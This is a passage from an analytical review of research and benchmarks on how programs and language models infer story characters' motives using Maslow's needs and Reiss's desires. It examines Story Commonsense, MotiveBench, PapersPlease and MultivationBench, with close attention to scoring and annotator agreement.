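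They also tried forcing the program's choices from the two lists to agree, so that it couldn't choose food without physiological needs. The majority labels should obey this rule, because two annotators who chose the same Reiss label must also have chosen the need above it. But F1 fell slightly on both lists. The rule and a similar one for emotions made the program find more correct labels but also add more wrong ones. A wrongly chosen need can bring a wrong Reiss label with it, which may be why the rule didn't help.

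Another of their experiments addresses whether such programs merely match verbs to needs. They took events built around six verbs and compared the numbers representing each event before any training on the labels. In RoBERTa's representation, events with the same verb were close together. In the story graph, events with the same Maslow need were closer. The experiment used only six verbs, but the result suggests that Maslow's needs reflect something about a character's place in a story that can't be learned from the verb alone.

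*Modeling Human Motives and Emotions from Personal Narratives Using External Knowledge* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2021) also combines outside knowledge with character tracking. It uses personal narratives from social media instead of fixed-length short stories, and trains models to explain motives in words. Its results are more comparable to those on the free-text datasets than to the scores in the table.

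### Choosing one need when the emotion is known

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *COMMA*, changed the task further. They extracted 13,568 examples from Story Commonsense in which a character has both a motive and an emotion, and made their own split, with about 9,000 for training and 2,000 each for tuning and testing. The program takes as input the story so far, the current sentence, the character and the character's emotional reaction, and picks the single most plausible of Maslow's five needs.

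This task is easier because every example has a need to find and the program is also given the character's emotion, labelled in the same annotation project. If a character feels joy after a meal, the program can use the joy to infer the character's need. A program applied to a real person would seldom have that person's reaction already labelled.

The full system combines RoBERTa with a table of how often each word occurs with each category. It reached an F1 of 64.0, compared with 63.6 for RoBERTa alone. The table without RoBERTa reached 58.8, well above the 40.9 of a small neural network trained from scratch. Individual words therefore contain much of the information needed for this version of the task, which fits the strong results of TF-IDF in 2018.

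The exact values should be treated with some caution. Xie and colleagues say they report micro-averages. When a program chooses exactly one label for each item and each item has one right label, every mistake both adds a wrong label and misses the right one, so micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 must be equal. Their reported scores differ, and in some rows F1 is higher than both precision and recall.

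They also write that their selection of examples "avoids subjectivity and ambiguity", but the selection can't remove the disagreement in the annotations it draws on. In one of their examples, Gina's friend Lisa comes to visit, and "when she got off the bus she was pushing a stroller". The program must name Gina's motive, although the person getting off the bus is presumably Lisa.

Xie and colleagues also ran the task in reverse, giving a language model a need and an emotion and asking for the character's next act. Judges rated how well the acts followed from both, on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-2's average was 2.12, and it fell to 1.63 when the model wasn't given the need. BART's average fell only from 1.98 to 1.85. The models had trouble with the need for stability, which the researchers suspect is too abstract for them. When a character named Tim had that need, BART had him go to buy new shoes.

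RoBERTa dates from 2019, and the version that Xie and colleagues used has 340 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have. None of these scores indicates how well a current model could do with the same labels.

### How high a program could score

Even an ideal program couldn't reach an F1 of 100 on these labels, because they depend partly on who happened to be on each panel. If half of all readers would choose love for Nora's cake, a panel of three will give love a majority half the time. A program that knew exactly what share of readers would choose love could still only guess what this panel decided.

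If each reader independently chooses a label with probability *q*, a majority of three chooses it with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. When *q* is 0.9, this probability is 0.97, so the majority is predictable. When *q* is 0.3, it is 0.22, so a program that predicts the majority won't choose the label will be wrong more than a fifth of the time.

To estimate the ceiling, we need to know how *q* varies from act to act. The published agreement figures show how often annotators use a typical label and how often a second annotator repeats the first one's choice. We can calculate the results below from these two rates if we assume that *q* follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

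| Comparison | F1, Maslow | F1, Reiss |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's labels against another's | 45 | 29 |
| A new panel's majority against the first panel's | 53 | 36 |
| A program that knew *q* for every act and label | 66 | 51 |

These numbers are rough. They treat all the labels on a list as equally common and equally hard, while the real F1 depends mostly on the common labels. A different curve for *q* would also change the last two rows. The ceiling is probably higher for test sets limited to lines with an agreed label, because that limit removes many of the disagreements.

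If the estimates are roughly right, the programs came closer to the highest achievable scores than their results suggest. Lee and colleagues' best F1 scores, 48.5 on the Maslow labels and 37.2 on the Reiss labels, are about what a second panel of three crowd workers might have achieved. The highest achievable F1 on the Reiss labels may be near 50 rather than 100.

Better programs therefore can't fix these labels. A program with the highest possible score would have learned how these crowd workers tend to label acts, including their mistakes. A program can also lose points for a sensible answer, as happened with "savings" for Tom's lost job.

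Researchers could avoid part of the problem by keeping the split votes and having programs predict the share of readers who would choose each label. Three votes give a poor estimate of that share, so such a test would need larger panels of readers, at least for a sample of the stories.

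## Multiple-choice tests of language models on written scenarios

The classifiers of 2018 to 2022 learned what counts as love or esteem from crowd workers' labels. Large language models can answer questions about a character's motives without this training, so researchers can test them with multiple-choice questions. One such test, *MotiveBench*, has 600 questions and 200 scenarios, each about a character with a short profile.

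Each scenario has three questions. One describes what the character does and asks for the most likely motive. Another gives the motive and asks what the character will do. The last gives neither and asks for both together. Each question has six options and its own version of the scenario, so a model can't find the answer to one question in the text of another.

### Writing and checking the questions

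Yong and colleagues wanted the scenarios to cover all five of Maslow's needs, with Reiss's desires nested under them as in Story Commonsense. Half of the scenarios start from Persona-Hub, a large collection of short character profiles, a quarter from Amazon reviews and a quarter from Blogger posts. They used language models to search the reviews and posts for people whose reasons reflect a need, such as a customer who buys a phone to keep in touch with family.

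One language model then drafted the questions over up to five rounds, and three others criticised the logic, the answer and the difficulty. The researchers' instructions were to include irrelevant details in each scenario and wrong options based on those details. Strong models then answered the questions, and the researchers used the results to select a balanced mix of easy, medium and difficult ones. They also edited every question by hand, spending about six minutes on each.

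Fifteen annotators checked the questions, with five assigned to each. Each annotator divided six points among the options according to how correct they seemed. At least three of the five agreed on 98.17% of questions, and at least four agreed on 82.5%. The option with the most points matched the preset answer on 93% of questions; on the other 42, the annotators preferred a different option. The researchers then corrected inconsistent questions so that the final answers follow the consensus.

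The paper concludes that the annotators' backgrounds made little difference. The annotators came from fields as different as law, art and metallurgical engineering, but their average age was 23.7 and all had at least reached undergraduate level. Their answers therefore can't show whether older people or people without a university education would choose the same motives.

### Choosing a motive without naming its category

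One question is about Samantha, a country musician with deep roots in her community. She is working with barbecue cooks across Texas, visiting their restaurants and learning their traditions. Given her commitment to authenticity and to her audience, what will she do next, and why? The last column below is an interpretation and isn't part of the test.

| Option | What Samantha does | Her motive | Closest Maslow need |
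|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a promotional video about barbecue | To improve her public image | Esteem |
| B | Writes a barbecue cookbook | A passion for cooking | Self-actualization |
| C | Writes an emotional ballad about her experiences | To deepen her connection with the community | Love |
| D | Organizes a concert to raise funds | Commitment to local causes | Love or self-actualization |
| E | Joins a famous chef on a cooking show | The pursuit of fame | Esteem |
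| F | Plans a barbecue festival | To promote community engagement | Love |

The correct answer is C, but GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, chose D. Identifying Samantha's motive as love would not be enough to select C, because F also fits that need and D may too. A model could also choose C without any information about Maslow's needs. The question therefore tests whether a model can recognise a plausible motive, whereas Story Commonsense tests whether a program can name the motive's category.

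A model with a perfect score might still apply the labels "love" and "esteem" differently from human annotators. Such a score would mainly support a value vocabulary that records motives in plain phrases, since the model chose between such phrases.

The question also depends on more than Samantha's motive. *MotiveBench* explains the human choice on the grounds that a musician most naturally expresses herself by writing a song. This is a good reason to expect a ballad, but it concerns her profession more than what she wants.

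### All three answers have to be right

GPT-4o had the highest overall score of the 29 models, at 80.89%. Qwen2.5-72B came next at 78.61%, followed by the smaller Qwen2.5-32B at 78.03%, and Baichuan2-13B came last at 24.59%. A scenario counts as correct only if the model answers all three of its questions correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5%. The researchers repeated the test with the options in six different orders and averaged the results, because models often choose an option because of its position.

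GPT-4o did much better on single questions than its overall score suggests.

| Source of the scenarios | Motive | Behaviour | Both | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Hub | 93.8% | 91.3% | 90.1% | 76.9% |
| Amazon | 96.7% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 92.2% |
| Blogger | 93.9% | 88.8% | 92.6% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o answered about 93% of the 600 questions correctly. If its mistakes were independent, multiplying the three accuracy rates for each source would give an expected overall score of 80.7%, almost exactly the actual score. A mistake on one question about a character therefore barely predicts mistakes on the other two. GPT-4o seems to have missed scattered questions rather than misunderstood a fifth of the characters.

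Yong and colleagues take the 80.89% as proof of a gap between GPT-4o and humans. They reason that the human level is 100% because the answers reflect human consensus. But one person can disagree with the consensus, and they never scored a person by the all-three rule. They couldn't have done so with their annotators, because each saw only one question per scenario.

We can use the agreement figures to bound how well a single annotator would have done. Exactly three annotators agreed on 15.67% of questions, and four or five agreed on 82.5%. If we treat each annotator's highest-scored option as their answer, the average annotator chose the most popular answer on between 76% and 93% of questions. If that annotator's mistakes were as scattered across scenarios as GPT-4o's, they would have got all three questions right in 44% to 79% of scenarios.

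So GPT-4o may well have matched the consensus more often than a typical annotator did. The comparison is a little unfair to the annotators, because the researchers corrected some questions after seeing the annotators' answers, and people might find the final version easier. A fair test would give new participants the complete scenarios and score them the same way as the models.

The absolute score also depends on which questions the researchers selected. They included a set share of difficult ones, judging difficulty by how well strong models did. A different mix would have raised or lowered every score, so GPT-4o's 80.89% doesn't measure how often it would understand people in everyday life.

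Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B helped produce the questions and then took the test, which may have favoured their families' style of reasoning. Even so, neither outperformed GPT-4o. Chung and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with Grok and Gemini in their test on picture stories.

### Love and belonging

Yong and colleagues also broke down the scores of ten models by Maslow need.

| Need | Average of ten models | GPT-4o |
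|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 78.9% | 85.8% |
| Safety | 77.0% | 83.2% |
| Love and belonging | 68.3% | 77.3% |
| Esteem | 70.1% | 80.0% |
| Self-actualization | 76.5% | 82.8% |

The paper suggests that models score low on love because they imitate emotional language without understanding the causes of emotions, and because texts often leave the need for love implicit. But the average score for esteem is less than two points higher, and three of the ten models scored lowest on esteem. The models seem to be weak on both of the needs that mostly concern other people.

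Human annotators had similar trouble in Story Commonsense, where they agreed least on labels such as belonging, approval and status. The consensus answers in these scenarios may be less clear. We could check this by comparing how often the five annotators agreed on love scenarios and on physiological ones, but the published agreement figures combine all needs.

The source of the scenarios may also affect the scores. Models scored much higher on the Amazon scenarios than on the others, and reasons for buying a product may involve food, health or safety more often than friendship. If the 200 scenarios are split about evenly, each need has only around forty, so a few unusually hard ones could lower the average for love by several points. Testing ten models would not correct for this, because all ten answered the same questions.

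### Does reasoning step by step make models worse?

Yong and colleagues ran the whole test again and told the models to think step by step before answering. This lowered the overall scores of 26 of the 29 models, including GPT-4o, which fell to 76.33%. They explain that people choose the consensus answer by intuition, while a model that considers every option can end up rejecting it.

The results for single questions suggest that, at least for GPT-4o, reasoning mainly worsened predictions of what people would do. With reasoning, its accuracy on these behaviour questions fell from 91.7% to 88.8%. Its accuracy on motive questions, about why people had acted, fell only slightly, from 94.5% to 93.9%. On the combined questions, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.5%.

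In some cases, the answer a model reaches after reasoning is at least as good as the official one. In one *MotiveBench* scenario, John, a music producer who has built his career on discovering and mentoring new talent, rearranges his schedule to record an unknown musician's first album. When GPT-4o answered directly, it chose the official answer, that John believes in the musician's potential. After reasoning, it chose the answer that John finds mentoring rewarding. *MotiveBench* presents this as overthinking, but John's career supports the second answer just as well, and he could easily have both motives.

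Later evidence on step-by-step reasoning is mixed. *SI-Bench* (2025) scores the replies that models suggest in conversations between people. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 5.94 to 5.73, while GPT-4o's rose from 4.54 to 5.07. Writing a good reply is a different task from choosing a motive, but these results are some evidence against the view that reasoning generally harms performance on social tasks.

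### A separate skill or general ability?

Yong and colleagues argue that their test adds a new dimension to the evaluation of models. They compared model rankings on the test with those on LiveBench, which covers six general abilities, including mathematics, coding and language comprehension. The average correlation was 0.8175, which they describe as distinctive.

That is a high correlation. Its square is 0.67, so about two-thirds of the variation in one ranking goes with variation in the other. Some of the remaining third is probably measurement error, which lowers correlations:

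observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If both tests had a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.91 would produce the observed one. To show that reasoning about motives is a separate skill, the researchers would need to find that it correlates less with the six LiveBench abilities than they do with one another.

The scores also seem to reflect general ability, since they rose with model size. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 57%, medium-sized models 62% and the largest 71%.

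### Consensus and the correct motive

When people strongly agree on the answer to a question, a model that chooses a different one has probably missed something most readers would notice. But a popular answer may only be the most conventional one.

In one question, Yara, whose baby has allergies, is active in groups for parents of children with allergies. She eats at a café that takes great care over ingredients. GPT-4o predicted that she would tell others about the café to help the allergy community, but the correct answer is that she thanks the staff. She might easily do both.

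Yong and colleagues say that GPT-4o neglected Yara's emotions, and they call it "overly idealistic" for predicting a fundraising concert in the musician's case. But in another question, about a woman recovering from a car crash, the correct answer is that she organizes meetings to support other survivors, so predicting that someone will help others isn't always a mistake. The researchers give examples of GPT-4o's errors but don't count them, so we can't tell whether it predicts too much kindness in general. They also asked it to explain its answers only after it had given them, and such explanations may not reflect how it chose the answers.

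*Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) fixes the character's motive when the scenario is built, so every question has a definite answer that does not rely on consensus. A user describes somebody's behaviour, and the assistant has to decide between two contrasting motives, such as romantic and platonic interest. The test's designers still have to make sure that the behaviour reveals the motive.

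### Scores since 2024

All 29 models in the original test date from 2024 or earlier. *HumanLLM* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, which scored 81.7%. That score weights the three sources equally. With the original weighting, which counts Persona-Hub twice, it would be 80.6%, almost the same as before.

Qwen3-8B scored 71.9% on the test, and 74.3% after training on material from Reddit, Twitter, Amazon and Blogger. Amazon and Blogger also supplied half of the test's scenarios, so the training might have given the model an advantage. But it gained only 0.3 points on the Amazon scenarios and 3.0 on those from Persona-Hub, so shared sources probably don't explain most of the improvement.

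None of these is a leading model of 2026, and related tests give only partial evidence about newer models. *NICE* (2026) covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it tests social intelligence in general, using 137 items in which models rank possible responses. *SI-Bench* scores the understanding of motivation separately, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.04 to GPT-4o's 5.63. Current models would therefore probably beat GPT-4o on scenarios like Samantha's, though these results are not enough to predict a particular score.

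Even a very high score would need checking, because *Social-R1* (2026) reports that models trained only to give the right final answer sometimes take the shortcut of matching words in the options. A simple control would be to remove the scenario and see how often a model still chooses the correct option. Recognising intentions may also be easier than other parts of social understanding. On *SocialReasonBench* (2026), which asks questions about videos, GPT-4o recognised intentions correctly 85% of the time, close to people's overall accuracy on the test, but it scored only 50% on questions about what would have happened if events had gone differently.

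### Deciding whose need comes first

A language model could do any one of three tasks well and still be bad at the other two: recognising a motive, naming its category, and weighing it against someone else's need. For example, if Nora bakes a cake for her new neighbours, the model has to choose "she hopes to make friends" over "she wants to use up some eggs" to recognise her motive. It has to put that hope under love to name the category. If it can help only one person, it may also have to decide whether Nora's wish for friends matters more or less than a stranger's need for food.

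*PapersPlease* (Myung, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests only the ranking of needs. It uses Clayton Alderfer's theory, which reduces Maslow's five needs to three: existence (bodily needs and safety), relatedness (relationships with others) and growth (personal development). The model plays an immigration inspector in a fictional country. Applicants with incomplete documents plead to be let in, and the inspector is allowed very few exceptions but risks severe punishment. The benchmark has 3,700 cases, most of them repeats of 300 basic stories with the applicant's gender, race or religion added.

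The table shows how many of the 100 basic stories for each need ended in approval.

| Model | Existence | Relatedness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 47 | 74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89 | 53 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83 | 11 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 | 11 | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out refusals, Llama 3.1 8B approved existence, relatedness and growth stories at nearly equal rates (95%, 93% and 97%). It seems to reverse Alderfer's order when refusals are counted, because it refused to answer thirteen of the existence stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected every applicant. But when Myung and colleagues showed the models three applicants at once and told them to admit one, Claude mostly chose the applicant with an existence need. Its blanket rejections therefore probably reflect adherence to the rules, and are weak evidence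 of which needs it puts first.

The stories differ in other ways too. In one growth story, a programmer has been invited to present cybersecurity software at a summit, while in one relatedness story, the applicant hopes to find an old mentor. An inspector might admit the programmer because the country could use the software. Such differences could explain why five of the six models approved more growth stories than relatedness stories, contrary to Alderfer's order, even if the models have no general preference for growth. Applicants' identities also affected some decisions. For example, Llama 4 Maverick approved fewer applicants when the story described them as Black, Asian or Hindu.

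Myung and colleagues treat departures from Alderfer's order as a possible sign that a model is less aligned with people, but his theory is about which needs drive a person's own behaviour. A hungry man may look for food before he looks for friends, but that doesn't mean an official should admit him ahead of someone who misses her family. The researchers didn't ask people to make the same decisions, and they recommend measuring human priorities in future studies.

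In *Can Social Concepts Support Value Conflict Resolution in Language Models?*, Biro (2026) gave two small Gemma models a score from 1 to 5 for each of a person's Maslow needs and asked them to predict how that person would act in a dilemma. The models chose from six actions spaced one point apart on a scale. Profiles dominated by physiological, safety or belonging needs generally moved the average choice by less than 0.05 points. A strong need for esteem moved it by 0.56 points in the smaller model but by 0.05 in the larger one. Biro didn't compare the predictions with people's real choices, so the scores may deserve as little weight as the larger model gave them.

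## A test with both lists on picture stories

Recognising a motive and naming its category are different tasks, best compared on the same acts. Chung and colleagues do this in *MultivationBench*, published in July 2026. The benchmark has 1,000 stories told in pictures and text, in which the main characters perform 4,023 acts. Each act comes with four questions, 16,092 in all, and any question can have more than one right answer.

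Two of the four questions use Maslow's expanded list of eight needs, and the other two use Reiss's sixteen desires. Each list has a named version, whose options are the categories with short definitions, and a described version, whose options are plain statements of what the character might want. Each category has one matching statement, so both Maslow questions have eight options and both Reiss questions have sixteen.

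In one story, a woman with a pink mohawk sets off on a road trip with her partner. One Maslow option is love and belongingness, which the described version words as wanting to deepen her connection with her partner and share the excitement. The Reiss version divides this wish more finely into wanting intimate moments with her partner (romance), companionship with her partner (social contact) or lasting family memories (family). Some of the other options are rather strained, such as vengeance, in which she hopes to outpace rival travellers.

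The stories come from three existing collections, one of short sequences that resemble social media posts and two of longer, more cinematic stories. Two language models, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, picked out the acts, wrote the described motives and reviewed each other's work. People then removed acts that the pictures didn't clearly show or that seemed too trivial to have an interesting motive. These checks left 4,023 of the 4,382 candidates.

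For Grok-4.1-Fast, the benchmark mostly tests reading, because the pictures add little to the text. Its overall F1 was 55.0 with pictures and text, 54.0 with text alone and 37.0 with pictures alone.

### Debbie's phone

Chung and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the test with a story about Debbie, who is at a formal dinner. Oliver checks his phone while they are talking, leaving her in silence, and she then moves her hand toward a phone. The correct answer at this point is that she is curious and wants new information, which comes under cognitive needs. Two pictures later, the screen shows a photograph of several people. The correct answer is now that she is lonely at the dinner and wants to feel close to her family, which comes under love and belonging.

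The two questions concern different acts, reaching for the phone and looking at the photograph, though the researchers present the change as a reader revising an earlier guess after learning more. The answer to the first question remains curiosity even after the photograph has made loneliness more likely. A reader who guessed straight away that Debbie was lonely, perhaps because Oliver had just ignored her, would be wrong on that question. A machine that kept these labels would also record two motives within a minute, when Debbie probably had only one.

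From one act to the next, the correct set of Maslow needs changes in 52% of cases and the correct set of Reiss desires in 63%. Chung and colleagues treat these changes as updates that a model must make. Many may not require a model to revise its earlier labels, since a character who eats lunch and then rings her mother has one motive and then another.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether the models use context. For 150 acts, they removed up to three of the earlier pictures and the accompanying text but kept the act and the options the same. The average F1 of five models on the described motives was 44.8 with the full story and 44.0 with three earlier pictures removed. Either the models make little use of the earlier story or most of these acts can be understood without it. Giving people the same shortened stories would show which explanation is right.

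### Why the annotators agreed more than in 2018

Three graduate students decided which labels were correct. For Maslow's needs, their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.81 in the named version and 0.79 in the described version. For Reiss's desires, it was 0.75 in both. It is unclear how the two versions can have separate values, because according to the appendix, the annotators recorded only one set of needs and one set of desires for each act, and both versions use these same answers.

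These values are far above the alphas of 0.30 and 0.24 in Story Commonsense. The difference is easier to interpret as a repeat rate, the chance that a second annotator chooses a label that the first one chose:

repeat rate = *p* + κ × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of acts on which annotators use a typical label. The correct answers contain an average of 1.07 needs and 1.11 desires per act, so *p* is about 13% for a need and 7% for a desire. This gives a repeat rate of about 83% for needs and 77% for desires, compared with 45% and 29% in Story Commonsense.

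The choice of coefficient explains little of the gap, because alpha and kappa are nearly equal on large datasets. Rare labels don't explain it either. Rashkin and colleagues warned that uneven categories lower alpha, but their annotators used a typical Reiss label on about 6% of lines, almost the same share as in this test.

Training is a more likely cause. The students had lessons on the categories and feedback on their first hundred acts, whereas the crowd workers of 2018 had only a tutorial. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combined the results of 96 annotation studies and found that annotators with intensive training agreed 86% of the time, compared with 75% for those with a little training and 70% with none. The studies dealt with word meanings and transcriptions of speech, so the effect on motive labels could be larger or smaller.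 In phonetic transcription alone, agreement ranged from 26% without training to 78% with intensive training.

The average difference in agreement between light and intensive training is 11 points, which would account for less than a third of the gap between the two datasets. The number of annotators may also matter, since Bayerl and Paul found that agreement tends to fall as more people take part. Three students labelled all of MultivationBench, while Story Commonsense drew its three annotators per line from a large crowd.

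The acts in MultivationBench were probably easier to label too. Some lines in Story Commonsense had no motive to find. In MultivationBench, before the final labelling, two language models had proposed a motive for each act and people had removed doubtful cases. The students also received a written description of the act and the definitions of all the categories. The crowd workers for Story Commonsense had to work out from a sentence what the character was trying to do, put it into words and then choose a label.

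So we can't conclude from 0.75 versus 0.24 that Reiss's sixteen desires work better than the nineteen labels used in 2018. The high kappas show that people can apply either list consistently under favourable conditions, but we can't tell which condition matters most because Chung and colleagues changed all of them together.

### Scoring a cowboy's motives

In one story, a cowboy leads his friends toward a forest while holding the reins of a spare horse. The correct Maslow labels are love, because he shares an adventure with friends, and esteem, because he leads them. As with Nora's cake, a model that chooses only one of the two labels gets an F1 of 0.67 but no exact match.

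The cowboy is unusual, since 93% of acts have only one correct need and 91% have only one correct desire. For these acts, giving two possible answers instead of guessing one can raise a model's F1 but lower its exact-match score. Suppose a model has correctly narrowed the need to love or esteem but has no basis for choosing between them. If it chooses both, its F1 is always 0.67 and it never gets an exact match. If it picks one at random, its average F1 falls to 0.50, but it gets an exact match half the time.

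The next table gives the scores of a human panel and five of the eight models, with exact match first and F1 second. The panel consisted of three other graduate students who had not helped choose the correct labels.

| Questions | Human panel | Grok-4.1-Fast | Gemini-3-Flash | o4-mini | Llama-4-Maverick | Phi-4-multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maslow, named | 70.6 / 81.5 | 41.9 / 63.3 | 33.1 / 58.9 | 44.1 / 62.6 | 47.3 / 59.1 | 47.5 / 51.0 |
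| Maslow, described | 78.6 / 87.6 | 31.2 / 63.2 | 43.2 / 62.8 | 24.7 / 61.1 | 21.7 / 54.8 | 52.9 / 57.7 |
| Reiss, named | 60.7 / 74.2 | 37.2 / 48.3 | 36.0 / 47.2 | 26.9 / 47.8 | 38.3 / 46.3 | 28.6 / 31.4 |
| Reiss, described | 63.9 / 72.9 | 17.2 / 45.1 | 30.7 / 46.0 | 10.8 / 41.0 | 14.0 / 36.7 | 28.0 / 31.2 |

On described needs, Phi-4 has the best exact match of any model, but Grok has the best F1. We can use the two scores to estimate how often each model's answer includes the right need. On an act with one correct label, an inexact answer that includes it earns an F1 of at most 0.67. Grok's answers must therefore include the right need on at least 31.2 + (63.2 − 31.2) / 0.67, or about 79%, of acts. The minimum is about 60% for Phi-4 and 92% for the human panel. Grok is much closer to people at finding the right need than at matching the annotators' labels exactly, because it often adds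 needs that the annotators didn't choose.

Exact match is a poor measure for ranking these models. The most common need makes up 36% of the correct labels, so a program that always chose it would score roughly 30% to 39% on exact match for the Maslow questions. In the described version, o4-mini and Llama-4-Maverick score below that range and Grok scores near the bottom of it, but all eight models beat the program on F1.

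### Too many motives

Most of the models make far more errors by adding labels that the annotators did not choose than by missing correct ones. Chung and colleagues call the first kind of error over-interpretation. Grok and Gemini make nearly three times as many over-interpretations as misses. The gap is widest for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B, with over 31,000 over-interpretations and about 7,000 misses.

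The researchers suggest that models fail to discard cues from earlier in the story as new evidence arrives. If this were the main cause, removing earlier parts of the story should make answers more precise. In the experiment with 150 acts, average exact match rose only from 23.4% to 24.9% when one or two earlier steps were missing, and to 23.8% when three were missing.

The instructions may explain more of the gap between models and annotators, who usually chose one motive. The prompt read, "if multiple motivations are possible, select all that apply", and several motives are possible for almost any act. The woman on the road trip may want her partner's company, new sights and a break from routine, and a model that selects all three has followed the instruction literally. The next line of the prompt asked for the "best answer(s)", which leaves open how strong a motive must be to count.

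The human panel also had some protection against this kind of error. Chung and colleagues took the majority vote of the three testers, which dropped any motive that only one of them selected. Each model answered alone. We can't tell how well a single tester would have done, or whether a vote among three models would have dropped many of their extra labels.

Over-prediction would be a serious fault in a value vocabulary. If a machine recorded love, esteem, safety and curiosity as the motives behind Nora's cake, the list would probably include her real motive, but it wouldn't help the machine respond to her.

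### How much of the difficulty belongs to the list

Both people and models do worse with Reiss's sixteen desires than with Maslow's eight needs. In the next table, the best model is the one with the highest F1 on each task, so it varies by task.

| Version | Human F1, Maslow to Reiss | Drop | Best model F1, Maslow to Reiss | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 81.5 to 74.2 | 7.3 | 63.3 to 48.3 | 15.0 |
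| Described | 87.6 to 72.9 | 14.7 | 63.2 to 46.0 | 17.2 |

People's scores drop 85% as much as the best models' scores when the questions describe the motives, and about half as much when they use category names. Much of the extra difficulty therefore seems to come from the Reiss list, or at least from how the questions present it. In the road trip story, for example, a reader who is sure that the woman wants to be with her partner can answer the Maslow question but still has to choose between romance, social contact and family on the Reiss question.

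Doubling the number of options also makes guessing less successful. Choosing one label at random would give an F1 of about 13 on the Maslow questions and 7 on the Reiss questions. But people rarely choose at random, so this accounts for only a small part of the drop in their scores.

Plain descriptions seem to help people with Maslow's needs but not with Reiss's desires. With descriptions, the human panel's F1 was 6 points higher on Maslow but about a point lower on Reiss, although exact match on Reiss rose by 3 points. If the panel had found the Reiss questions hard mainly because names like "idealism" are abstract, descriptions should have helped more. Some descriptions may have made the questions harder by departing from the definitions. The test defines Reiss's family as the desire to raise one's own children, but the family option for the road trip is about making family memories, which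 would also suit a couple without children.

The annotators who chose the correct labels had less trouble with the longer list than the testers did. Their kappa fell only from about 0.80 on needs to 0.75 on desires. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate the highest possible scores on Story Commonsense, a second panel that agreed as well as these annotators would have an F1 of about 88 on needs and 84 on desires. The testers came close to 88 with described needs but scored about ten points below 84 on desires.

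This difference probably reflects training, because Chung and colleagues describe detailed training for the annotators but none for the testers. The annotators may have learned from feedback on a hundred acts when to choose social contact over family, or status over power. Someone who has read only the definitions would not know those conventions. If so, the finer list works well only among people who have learned to apply it in the same way.

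The models had no worked examples either. They might score somewhat higher if researchers gave them the annotators' feedback as well as the definitions. A higher score would show that the models could learn how these three students use Reiss's list, but not whether the students were right about the characters.

### Easy and hard labels

The average F1 across models is between 50% and 60% for eating, safety and romance, but only 20% to 30% for self-actualization, transcendence, status and independence. Chung and colleagues explain that the easy labels often have an obvious sign in a single scene, such as a plate of food, a danger or a kiss, while the hard ones depend on a character's goals, values or social position.

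The pattern resembles the one in Story Commonsense, where agreement between annotators was highest for food and romance and among the lowest for status and independence, so it probably isn't just a weakness of particular models. But we can't check whether the people in this study also found status and independence hard, because the published results for people combine all the labels.

Some labels may also score low because they are rare. Suppose a model finds 80% of the acts with a label and wrongly adds the label to 5% of the others. Its F1 on that label is 83% if the label is correct for 30% of all acts, but 38% if it is correct for only 2%, because false alarms then outnumber correct uses. The model recognises the motive equally well in both cases. Some labels in MultivationBench are more common than others, so differences in their F1 scores partly reflect how common they are.

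Over-prediction makes this effect stronger. A model that often adds self-actualization as a second or third choice will have a low F1 on that label if annotators seldom use it. For a story about a woman starting a business, annotators might choose esteem and leave out self-actualization as too grand, while the model predicts both. The disagreement would then come from how readily each applies the label, and might have little to do with understanding the woman.

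### Getting a whole story right

Chung and colleagues also count how often a model answers every question about a story correctly. Phi-4 scores highest, at 0.8%, and the lowest score is zero. They conclude that current models rarely track a character's motives through a whole story.

The measure is strict. An average story has four acts with four questions each, and one extra label on any answer makes the whole story count as wrong. The human panel's average exact match over the four tasks was 68.5%. If its mistakes were random, it would get all sixteen questions right in 0.2% of average-length stories. Its real score would probably be higher, since some stories are shorter and hard questions tend to fall in the same stories. Without that score, we can't say how far the models fall short of people on this measure.

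Phi-4's score is much higher than it would be if its mistakes were spread randomly across questions. In that case, with its average exact match of 39.2%, it would get every answer right in fewer than one in a million stories of average length. Short stories explain some of the difference, and the rest suggests that some stories are much easier for it than others. Llama-4-Maverick got every answer right in 15.8% of stories when the questions only named Maslow's needs, but in 2.7% when the questions described the needs.

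Those two versions have the same correct answers, so comparing them can show whether a model's answers are consistent. Llama-4-Maverick chose exactly the right needs for 47.3% of acts in the named version and 21.7% in the described version, so its answers must have differed between versions for at least 25.6% of acts. For o4-mini, the minimum is 19.4%. Chung and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference between knowing the categories and applying them to a story, but the F1 scores differ much less, and some of the gap comes from adding extra labels.

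Counting these contradictions directly would be useful because it doesn't require knowing the character's true motive. If a machine's answer is that Debbie wants information when the options are category names, but that she misses her family when they are sentences, the answer depends on the form of the question. Readers may contradict themselves in the same way, so the human panel's answers could be checked too.

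### The models in the test

Grok and Gemini were tested on a test they had helped to build, which may have given them an advantage. Models from these two families had an average F1 about 9 points above the others, but this comparison includes several much smaller models. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no part in building the test, had an overall F1 of 53.1, close to Gemini's 53.7 and Grok's 55.0.

The researchers compared the named and described versions to check whether Grok and Gemini had an unfair advantage. The two models wrote the options only for the described version, so any benefit from their writing style should appear mainly there. The researchers found no clear sign of one. However, the comparison can't detect a benefit from the choice of acts, because the two models proposed the acts for both versions. Acts that were easy for Grok and Gemini to interpret may have been more likely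 to enter the test.

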